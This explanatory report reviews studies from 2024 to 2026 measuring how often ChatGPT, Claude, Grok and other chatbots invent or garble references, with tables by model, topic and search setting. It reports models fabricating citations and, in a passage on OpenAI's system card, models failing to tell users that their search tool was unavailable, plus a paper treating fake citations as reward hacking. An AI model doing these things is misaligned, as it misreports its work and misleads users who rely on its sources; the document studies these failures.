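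Some later researchers replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, scored each reference on six bibliographic details and on its relevance to the question. An accurate reference to a real paper can therefore get a bad mark if the paper is off topic. Irrelevance was the most common failing among the chatbots they tested, affecting 62% of references, while 34% had a faulty title.

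Researchers have not settled on a common definition since. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), studies check from three details to more than seven, and some use a yes-or-no verdict while others use thresholds, weighted scores or categories. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots' answers to patients, still uses Chelli and colleagues' two-of-three rule.

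ChatGPT no longer offers the models used in these tests. GPT-4, the better of the two that Walters and Wilder tested, was due to be replaced by GPT-4o on 30 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Google has renamed Bard to Gemini and replaced the model behind it.

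## Tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 in 2026

Three medical studies published in August and September 2026 checked references from newer versions of ChatGPT. One tested GPT-5.2 and two tested GPT-5.3. ChatGPT did not invent more than half of its references in any of the studies, but more than two-thirds of the references in each GPT-5.3 study had some fault.

### Ten topics in neurocritical care

Ali Seifi, a neurocritical care researcher in San Antonio, and Ali Seyfi, of a machine learning laboratory in Washington, chose neurocritical care as the field for *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, published in *Critical Care Explorations* on 25 August 2026. Neurocritical care is intensive care for patients with strokes, severe brain injuries or seizures that won't stop. Doctors in this field have to decide quickly, and on some questions they have little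 research to guide them.

On 10 March 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Grok-4 from Elon Musk's company xAI on ten topics. They used the paid web versions with search turned off, opened a new session for each topic and kept the first response. In the prompt, they asked for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and told the model to answer only from its training data and not to fabricate.

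GPT-5.3 was then a week old. OpenAI's announcement of 3 March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), reports 19.7% fewer hallucinations than in earlier models on subjects such as medicine and law when the model doesn't use the web. That is a relative reduction, so a rate of 30% would fall to about 24%. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test of factual accuracy, not from a count of references.

Two specialists looked up all 300 references in PubMed, Google Scholar and Crossref (a large registry of DOIs) without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reference from 0 to 3, on a scale adapted from one that Aljamaan and Malki had developed for chatbots. An accurate reference got 0, one with a minor error in the author, title, volume or pages got 1, one with the wrong title, author, journal or year got 2, and a fabricated one got 3. The specialists gave the same score to 286 of the references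 and settled the other 14 between them.

Each model supplied 100 references, so the counts below are also percentages. The paper reports how many references scored at least 1, at least 2 and exactly 3, and the other counts are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Score | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: accurate | 31 | 77 | 27 |
| 1: minor errors | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| 2: major errors | 17 | 2 | 16 |
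| 3: fabricated | 27 | 8 | 50 |
| Any fault (1 to 3) | 69 | 23 | 73 |

Of GPT-5.3's 69 faulty references, 42 led to a real publication. Most of Grok-4's faulty references, by contrast, were fabricated, but even Grok-4 fabricated exactly half of its references, not more.

Across the three models, 165 of 300 references (55.0%) had a fault and 85 (28.3%) were fabricated. The 55% fault rate is almost the same as the 56% that Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o, but it depends heavily on which models are included. Without Grok-4, the fault rate would be 46% and the fabrication rate 17.5%.

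The line between a major error and a fabrication is also less firm than it looks in the table. Seifi and Seyfi gave references with a wrong title or author a score of 2, but Walters and Wilder would probably have called some of them fabricated. Counting all 17 of GPT-5.3's major errors as fabrications would bring its fabrication rate to 44%, still less than half.

GPT-5.3's 27% fabrication rate is higher than GPT-4o's 20% in the Deakin study, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT got worse, because the subjects and prompts differed. The Deakin prompt asked for sources preferably from the last ten years, while this one excluded anything published before 2020. Ten lists are also a small sample. The rough calculation used earlier for the Deakin reviews, treating the ten topics as the units, gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 44% for GPT-5.3's fabrication rate and 50% to 88% for its total fault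 rate.

### Good topics and bad ones

GPT-5.3 produced between two and ten faulty references out of ten. The table gives the count for each topic.

| Topic | GPT-5.3, any fault | GPT-5.3, fabricated | DeepSeek-V3, fabricated | Grok-4, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Burst aneurysm and later loss of blood supply | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
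| Monitoring the brain with several instruments | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Seizures that continue despite anaesthesia | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Drugs that draw water out of the brain | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Control of body temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reversing blood thinners after a brain haemorrhage | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Large strokes with dangerous swelling | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
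| Blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In two of the ten topics, skull pressure and brain monitoring, GPT-5.3 invented more than half of its references, so Mallett's headline was accurate for those topics.

Seifi and Seyfi point out that the models tended to do better on topics with large trials. For example, several trials with thousands of patients have examined blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, but no large randomised trial has examined monitoring with several instruments. This fits the Deakin finding on familiar and unfamiliar disorders.

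But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't closely fit how the individual models did. Grok-4 made no mistakes on skull pressure, where GPT-5.3 invented seven references. Temperature control was GPT-5.3's best topic and one of DeepSeek-V3's two worst. Since each model wrote only one list per topic, some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Missing identifiers

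Seifi and Seyfi also recorded whether each reference came with a DOI or PMID and whether that identifier led to the right publication. Among the 85 fabricated references, 46 (54.1%) had no identifier, 36 (42.4%) had a wrong one and 3 (3.5%) had one that resolved correctly. Only 26.0% of the other references, and 14.1% of the fully accurate ones, had no identifier.

Seifi and Seyfi take this as a sign that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 are partly calibrated, meaning that they leave out a number when they have little basis for it. The reason may be more mechanical. The DOI of a much-cited article often follows its title in the training text, so the model has a likely continuation. A title that the model has just made up has no DOI after it in the training text, so the model may be as likely to end the reference there as to start a string of digits.

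The pooled percentages make the pattern look stronger than it is within any one model. DeepSeek-V3 almost always gave an identifier and seldom fabricated, so it adds many real references with identifiers to the pool. According to counts calculated from the paper's percentages, GPT-5.3 left out the identifier in 16 of its 27 fabricated references (59%) and 26 of its 73 real ones (36%). For Grok-4 the shares were 60% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

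GPT-5.3 fabricated 16 of the 42 references it gave without an identifier (38%) and 11 of the 58 it gave with one (19%). A missing DOI is a reason for suspicion, but a reference with an identifier may still be fabricated.

Three fabricated references have a working identifier, which seems to contradict the paper's methods. Under those methods, an identifier counts as correct only if it opens a real publication with the cited title and authors, and a reference to such a publication isn't fabricated. Either the checkers applied the rule more loosely in these cases and accepted any identifier that opened a plausible article, or they misclassified three real references. If they misclassified them, the pooled fabrication rate falls only from 28.3% to 27.3%. If they applied the rule loosely, these are the most dangerous references in the set, as Seifi and Seyfi say, because a reader who only checks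 that the link works will accept them.

### Exactly ten, all recent, none invented

The prompt in this test asked for exactly ten articles and banned invented ones, two requirements that could conflict. If a model can produce only six suitable real articles, it can't list ten without inventing four, repeating some or breaking another rule. All 30 lists had ten entries, and most included invented articles.

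One likely reason is that a model can satisfy most such instructions through wording alone. It can write "2022" as easily as "1998", and format a tenth entry as easily as a ninth. But the text of a reference doesn't determine whether the article exists, so a ban on fabrication gives the model little guidance unless it has been trained to stop when it is unsure.

Models find it much harder to give real references when the publication years are restricted. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put 144 questions to four models without search and asked for exactly five references each time. In a second round, they also asked for references from a range of publication years that ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. The share of GPT-4o's references that their program could match to a real publication fell from 23.5% to 1.9%, although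 only about one in a thousand of its references had a year outside the range. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

The program was strict and left about half of GPT-4o's references undecided, so 1.9% probably underestimates the share that were real. Its strictness is less likely to explain the drop, because the same program checked both rounds. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. When Naser asked ten models for "recent and influential" references, 74.1% had no match in three databases, compared with 55.0% when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on recent work. New articles have had little time to gather citations, and the newest may be missing from the training data.

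The number of references requested can also affect how often a model fabricates them, though perhaps only when it exceeds the number of real articles the model can cite. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), a comparison in cardiology, all of ChatGPT-5's fabricated references came after the eleventh entry in a list. But when Zhao and colleagues asked for a broader survey with eight references instead of five, the share they could confirm rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet and barely changed for GPT-4o.

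Seifi and Seyfi didn't test their prompt without the ban on fabrication, so their results can't show how much the ban helped. They also didn't let the models return fewer than ten references, though that might not have been enough to stop the fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) told a set of freely downloadable models that they could abstain, but they almost never did. Those models had 8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger commercial models may respond differently.

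### Sources requested after the answer

Most people ask a chatbot a question, read the answer and perhaps then want to know where it came from, rather than starting with a request for ten references. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues imitated this in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, published on 18 August 2026. They took 20 questions about rosacea, a condition that reddens the face, from the question-and-answer site Quora. Between 22 and 24 December 2025, they put each question to the free web versions of the three chatbots, with search not enabled.

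The first prompt contained only the question, such as "What foods trigger rosacea?" The second prompt, sent after the model answered, was a request for full citations for "the specific external references used". Without a search, the model had consulted no external references, so a correct reply would have been that there were none, perhaps followed by suggestions for further reading.

ChatGPT-5.2 gave references for all 20 questions, 152 in total. In the answers that contained fabricated references, 18.2% to 50.0% of the references were fabricated. DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave references for every question, 103 in total, and the fabricated share in the affected answers was 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. It gave 43 references for the other six, and Uçar and colleagues found fabrication in only one of those six answers, where 12.5% of the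 references were fabricated.

They don't report an overall fabrication rate for any of the three, and one can't be calculated from the ranges, which leave out the answers without fabrications and don't show how long each list was. The ranges do set an upper limit, because if no answer from ChatGPT-5.2 had more than half of its references fabricated, the overall rate for the 152 can't be more than half either. One person checked all the references in PubMed and Google Scholar, which might not list a genuine web page for patients.

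### How declining changes the rate

Claude's 12.5% most likely means that one of the eight references in a single answer was fabricated. If so, Claude fabricated 1 of its 43 references, or about 2%. But it gave references for only six of the 20 questions. If it had also given seven references for each of the other 14 and fabricated 30% of them, it would have fabricated about 30 of 141, or 21%, with the same knowledge of rosacea. Its rate may be low largely because it gave no references for most of the questions.

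A larger test shows how much a fabrication rate can depend on whether declined requests count toward the total. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked models without search to fill the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3%.

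| Out of 100 requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | fewer than 3 |
| Fabricated reference | 10 | 13 |
| Reference to a real publication, with or without errors | 38 | at least 84 |
| Fabricated, as a share of references given | 21% | about 13% |

Topaz and colleagues calculated fabrications per request, and Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models. As a share of the references it actually gave, its rate is twice as high and worse than Sonnet 4.5's. Someone who uses every reference without checking will get slightly fewer fabricated ones from Opus, but each reference from Sonnet is more likely to be real, and Sonnet gives more than twice as many real ones.

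Declining was often the right response in this test. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues had removed was a fabricated one that had appeared in a published paper, so the model had no real reference to recover. Another real article might still have fitted the passage, but a model that can't identify one does less harm by giving no reference.

Sonnet 4.5 declined most of the time in the rosacea study and hardly ever here, so a model's tendency to decline isn't fixed. The two requests differed. One was for the sources the model had used, when it had used none, and the other was for a reference that would fit. Uçar and colleagues also used Claude's website, while Topaz and colleagues connected to the model directly, which can change the background instructions it receives.

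Something similar had happened with Google's Bard. Chelli and colleagues found that 91% of its references were hallucinated. But when Aljamaan and Malki asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts, Bard gave none, so it had no fabrication rate in that test.

### One review cited eight times

*Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (Kutluay and Kondil, 2026) examines a single conversation. In March 2026, the two orthopaedic surgeons asked ChatGPT-5.3 how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. ChatGPT divided the treatment into 15 steps. The surgeons then asked for three PubMed references for each step, and ChatGPT gave 45.

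Of these, 11 (24%) were accurate, 19 (42%) were real but had errors, and 15 (33%) were unverifiable. The last group may include real sources, because Kutluay and Kondil also put books and guidelines in it if PubMed didn't list them as articles. The fabrication rate was therefore at most 33%, unless they overlooked something. They counted 76% of the references as faulty, and a wrong PMID was enough to make a reference faulty. Several classic papers in the field had recognisable titles but wrong identifiers.

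The 11 accurate references were not 11 different articles. ChatGPT had listed the same review of open fracture treatment under eight of the 15 steps, correctly each time. It also listed two other sources twice. Counting every source once changes the picture:

| | All references | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 11 (24%) | 4 (11%) |
| Real, with errors | 19 (42%) | 19 (53%) |
| Unverifiable | 15 (33%) | 13 (36%) |
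| Total | 45 | 36 |

Repeated references can distort an accuracy rate in either direction. If ChatGPT had given the review a wrong page number, the same mistake would have been counted eight times and accuracy would have dropped to 3 out of 45. The figures for all references describe the list a user receives. Counting each source once comes closer to measuring how many publications the model can describe correctly. The Deakin and neurocritical care results don't include such a count.

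The abstract gives a third figure for accuracy, "11 (45.6%)", which can't be right as written, since 11 of 45 is 24.4%. The 45.6% is a score of 41 points out of 90, with two points for each accurate reference and one for each real reference with errors. A reader who takes it for the share of accurate references will think ChatGPT got almost twice as many right as it did.

Kutluay and Kondil suspect that requiring three references per step contributed to both the repeated and the invented references. When ChatGPT ran short of articles for a step, it could fill the list with a familiar review or a doubtful reference. In the eight steps where it used the review, its other references earned 28% of the possible points for accuracy, compared with 38% in the seven steps where it didn't. This difference is consistent with their suspicion, but it comes from one conversation and a handful of references.

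Web search was on during this conversation, unlike in the other two studies. The output didn't show whether ChatGPT had used it, so the 15 unverifiable references may have come from memory, from a search that went wrong, or from both.

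## What changes when ChatGPT can search the web

Web search lets ChatGPT copy a reference's details instead of predicting them. In two tests of ChatGPT-5 with search available, it invented 7% of its references in one and none in the other, provided the lists stayed short. But in the larger test, half of the references still had errors.

### How ChatGPT builds an answer with search

Suppose a nurse asks ChatGPT whether night shifts affect appetite and wants a full reference with a PMID. If ChatGPT searches for something like "night shift nurses appetite study", it can open some of the pages it finds, and their text becomes part of the model's input along with her question.

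If the input includes a web page that names Harlow and Petrov together, "Petrov" is by far the most likely continuation of "Harlow, J., &", even if their article was rare in the training text. But the model is still predicting the text, so the reference isn't guaranteed to match the page.

The simplest way for a false reference to get in is for the model to answer from memory, without searching or telling the user that it hasn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed to mention it 77.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives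 to discourage such behaviour, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. The improvement was smaller for GPT-6 Luna, the model free users get, whose failure rate was about a third of its predecessor's.

The nurse's search might also return too little, such as a hospital's news item that names the study but gives no volume, page numbers or PMID. She asked for a full reference, so the model may fill in likely numbers. It may also mix up two similar articles in its input, giving the title of one with the author names from the other.

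Links can be fabricated in the same way. Web addresses follow patterns, so a model that writes one out instead of copying it can produce a plausible address for a page that never existed. Even if the link works and every detail of the citation is right, the page may not support the claim.

### 350 questions about bones and joints

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, published in July 2026, Ethan Bernstein and five colleagues turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. The guidelines covered hip fractures, shoulder injuries, a hip disorder in children and cancer in the thigh bone. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 from their own paid accounts and asked for supporting references. They got 350 answers with 2,736 references, typically six to nine per answer.

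The students compared seven details of each reference with its PubMed record.

| Detail | References with this detail wrong | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|
| PMID | 1,020 | 37% |
| Title | 840 | 31% |
| Pages | 752 | 27% |
| Volume | 700 | 26% |
| Journal | 517 | 19% |
| Authors | 444 | 16% |
| Year | 198 | 7% |

ChatGPT got all seven details right in 1,350 references (49.34%) and fabricated 195 (7.13%). The other 1,191 were real but had at least one detail wrong or missing. So 50.7% of the references were faulty, but only one in seven of those was fabricated. The whole reference list was correct in 28 of the 350 answers (8%), and in none of the 45 answers about the children's hip disorder.

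Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if the study didn't exist, if PubMed didn't index it, or if the reference's PMID belonged to no published study. A real book, or an article in a journal that PubMed leaves out, would count as fabricated, so the 7.13% figure may be too high.

However, some of the references that the students accepted as real were partly invented. ChatGPT sometimes blended the titles of two similar studies. If a study similar to Harlow and Petrov's were called "Meal times of hospital nurses on rotating shifts", the blended title might be "Sleep and appetite in hospital nurses on rotating shifts". No article has that title, but a student who recognised the authors and the journal could record it as a real reference with a wrong title. Author lists had similar errors, with names left out, made up or taken from researchers who had published related work.

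A stricter checker would call some of the 444 references with wrong authors fabricated. Even if all of them were, and none was among the 195 already counted as fabricated, the fabrication rate would be 23%. Only one student judged each reference, and nobody checked the judgments, so some may be wrong.

ChatGPT made up some of the wrong PMIDs entirely. Others differed from the right number by one or a few digits, or belonged to a different article in the same journal or volume. ChatGPT did better with studies that had a distinctive title and authors than with studies that closely resembled others.

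The number of wrong years (198) is close to the number of fabricated references (195), and the two have the same median and range per answer. Perhaps the students marked every detail of a fabricated reference as wrong. If so, ChatGPT hardly ever got the year of a real article wrong, and about 32% of its real references had a wrong PMID.

### Searched or remembered?

These results don't show how much search helped, because Bernstein and colleagues left ChatGPT on its default setting, did not record when it searched, and ran no comparison with search turned off.

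A PMID with one wrong digit, like the dead DOIs in the Deakin study, looks like a number written from memory. The mistakes were unevenly spread. At least a quarter of the answers had no wrong PMIDs, while at least another quarter had five or more. If each reference independently had a 49% chance of being correct, an answer with eight references would be flawless about 0.4% of the time, far below the 8% that the students found. ChatGPT may have searched the web for only some questions, or some questions may have had better-known studies behind them.

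Search may not explain the low fabrication rate. Bernstein and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier test by McCavitt and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references on the hip fracture guideline. The prompts, accounts and search conditions differed, so the similar rates don't show that the models are equally good, but they give little reason to think that ChatGPT-5 with search did much better. GhostCite, a 2026 comparison of 13 models, found that search had no consistent effect.

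### When the list gets longer

The cardiology comparison mentioned earlier, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, gives a more favourable picture. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Riccardo Di Febo and eight colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT-5, with web search available, four questions about a pacemaker treatment that coordinates the two sides of a failing heart. They worded each question in four ways and asked for ten references with DOIs each time.

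They kept 154 references that fell within their date limits and found no fabrications. Some references had small mistakes in titles, authors or DOIs, but all led to real articles. The researchers corrected these mistakes without reporting how many there were, so their study has no overall error rate to compare with the 50.7%. Their request may also have made a search more likely because it explicitly asked for references with DOIs, while the orthopaedic prompts asked about treatment and also for support.

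Heart specialists rated a median of 90% of the articles ChatGPT found as clearly relevant, the highest share of the five tools tested. They didn't know which tool had found each article.

For a second test, the team chose a published systematic review on each question and asked ChatGPT for as many studies as the review included.

| Question | References requested | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Established and broad | 14 | 0 |
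| Established and specific | 11 | 0 |
| Emerging and broad | 22 | 9 |
| Emerging and specific | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 10 (17%) |

Of the 59 entries, 15 came after the eleventh place in their list. ChatGPT fabricated ten of those 15 and none of the other 44. Nine of the ten fabrications were among the last eleven entries in the list of 22.

Di Febo and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT fabricates references when a user asks for more than the evidence can supply. But human reviewers had found 22 suitable studies on the same question, so real ones were available. It seems more likely that ChatGPT ran out of studies it had found and filled the rest of the list with invented ones. Besides changing the length of the list, the second prompt excluded reviews, accepted only clinical trials and cohort studies (which follow groups of patients over time), and set a cut-off date. The team ran each prompt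 only once, and the inventions might have begun at a different point in another run.

Of the 59 references, 25 were to studies that the human reviewers had also included, compared with 16 of GPT-4's 119 references in Chelli and colleagues' 2023 test.

### Tools built around search

In October 2026, Ettien, Downing and colleagues reported in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (*Journal of the Medical Library Association*) that ChatGPT invented 125 of 177 references, or 71%, which seems to support Mallett's headline. But this result belongs with the early tests, because the librarians collected their data in August and September 2024. Most of those who noted a version of ChatGPT had used GPT-4o mini, and the researchers don't say whether ChatGPT searched the web.

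The study's main value is its comparison with other tools. The librarians asked six chatbots for articles on two topics, diets low in bacteria and a method of checking that patients have understood their instructions, then asked for "additional" articles up to three times. Perplexity is a search engine that writes answers from the pages it finds, and OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature.

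| Tool | Fabricated, all references | Fabricated, each reference counted once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (71%) | 125 of 154 (81%) |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63%) | 63 of 88 (72%) |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (42%) | 72 of 99 (73%) |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| OpenEvidence | none | none |

The abstract gives ChatGPT's rate as more than 80%, which is correct only if repeated references are counted once. The tools often gave the same real article to several librarians but rarely invented the same reference twice, so removing repeats removes mostly real references and raises the fabricated share. For Microsoft's Copilot, that share rises from less than half to almost three-quarters.

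ChatGPT's fabrication rate was 81% for the first request and 57% for the second, which asked for "real" articles. The topic had also changed, so the word "real" may have had no effect.

OpenEvidence's makers haven't revealed exactly how it works. Ettien and colleagues think it may use the search functions of existing literature collections instead of having a model generate the references. That would explain why it fabricated no references.

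OpenEvidence did equally well in an April 2025 test. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots ten questions parents have about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect in which the opening of the urethra is in the wrong place. Two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references.

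ChatGPT-4o gave 33 references, of which five (15%) were fabricated. Another 21 named a guideline without the details needed to identify a particular publication. Of the 12 that pointed to a particular publication, five (42%) were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 references, largely because 34 of them were equally vague. Vague references, like declined requests, keep the fabrication rate low without giving the reader a source.

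OpenEvidence got a perfect score for its references, but eight clinicians judged some of its advice unsafe. They reviewed the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and raised 78 flags for unsafe statements. Of these, 39 concerned OpenEvidence, including five of the nine that they rated severe. Kang and colleagues conclude that accurate citations don't guarantee safe content.

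### Links that lead nowhere

When ChatGPT searches, it often cites web pages by link instead of giving a full reference. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether such links work. If a link was dead, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If they found one, the page had existed but gone offline. Otherwise, they counted the link as invented.

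Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, but their method would also count a real page as invented if the archive had never visited it.

They applied it to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many rounds and write long reports. The table shows five of the ten.

| System | Links | Dead | Of all links, invented |
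|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% of links against 4.8%). But that conclusion depends on Gemini, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the average for ordinary models with search.

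GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both produced roughly 110 dead links, all of them invented. If the models had copied addresses from search results, some of the dead links would probably have led to real pages that had since gone offline. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models generated the addresses themselves, though the researchers couldn't look inside the systems to confirm it.

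A long list of links doesn't mean the links are good. In a second set of questions, from experts in 32 fields, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 per question, of which 4.2% were dead.

Rao and colleagues also built a small program, urlhealth, that a model can call while it writes. It requests each page, looks for an archived copy if the page is missing, and reports the result, so that the model can replace a bad link before the user sees it. They tried it on 435 of the expert questions. By their account, the share of GPT-5.1's links that were dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. (The starting figure is higher than 8.5% because it covers fewer questions and uses the program's own classification.)

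The 0.6% appears too low. The table of results lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead pages that once existed and another 1.8% as probably invented, for a total of 2.4%. The program also couldn't classify 19.7% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these unclassified links from all the models in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for GPT-5.1, its true rate was between 4% and 5%, still far below 16%.

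A model also has to act on the warnings. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

A link checker also cannot detect that a working link leads to the wrong page. In the Deakin study, 21 of GPT-4o's invented references had a DOI that opened an unrelated article, and all 21 would pass a link check.

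### Real pages that don't support the claim

Rao and colleagues cite two recent tests of deep research agents that compared cited pages with the sentences that cited them. In DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues, 2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems. In DRACO (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That score is a grade, so it doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were unsupported.

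A 2023 audit of AI search engines found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences. This figure can't be compared directly with the 78% to 94% because it measures sentences rather than citations, and it counts a sentence with no citation as unsupported.

DeepResearch Bench assumes that the cited pages can be opened, but Rao and colleagues found many dead links in answers to the same questions. Suppose an agent gives 100 links and ten are dead, as with OpenAI's agent. If 78% to 94% of the remaining 90 support their sentences, the reader has 70 to 85 useful citations. Few of the other 15 to 30 are invented. Most are pages that have gone offline or don't contain what the answer attributes to them.

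### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI measures how often ChatGPT's statements are wrong, not how often its references are. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the release of GPT-5, covers answers to the kind of questions people ask ChatGPT, with search available.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
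| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5 main as the successor to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, as the successor to o3. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 main is smaller than the step from o3 to GPT-5 thinking.

These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT fabricates references. Most claims in an ordinary answer are easier to get right than a page number, and most answers contain no full references. Ettien and colleagues point to an extreme case. GPT-4o mini had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on a public leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a document. When they asked for articles, mostly using some version of that model, 81% of the distinct references they received were invented.

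OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. GPT-6 Sol and Luna also improved on their predecessors. Because OpenAI chose conversations in which models had already failed, the error rates are weak evidence of how often the models make errors in normal use. Unlike the announcement of GPT-5.3, OpenAI's description of this test doesn't separate answers with search from answers without it.

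The newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on factual accuracy. The outside tests of ChatGPT's references described so far all used GPT-5.3 or earlier models, so they can't show whether GPT-6's gains in factual accuracy extend to its references.

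## Comparing many models by one procedure

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, the neurocritical care test, reports fabrication rates of 50% for Grok-4 and 27% for GPT-5.3. If references in the same list aren't treated as independent, this gap could be due to chance (P = .069). Ten lists per model were too few to determine which of the two fabricates more.

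A program can check far more references than two specialists can, so researchers can put the same questions to a dozen models, repeat them and change one condition at a time. In Zhao and colleagues' test of 144 questions, the share of GPT-4o's references that they could confirm had a 95% interval of 18.9% to 28.1%, even after they allowed for clustering. The rough interval for the six Deakin reviews was 4% to 36%.

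The drawback is that a program needs a fixed rule for what counts as a match between the text and a database record, and a different rule can change a model's rate by tens of percentage points.

### Thirteen models and forty fields

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each request named an example paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. Half of the requests had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the rest had both off. In total, the researchers asked for about 375,000 references and got about 332,000 that their program could read. Of these, 50.3% were invalid, meaning the program found no publication with nearly the same title.

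| Model | Invalid, all requests | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
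| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

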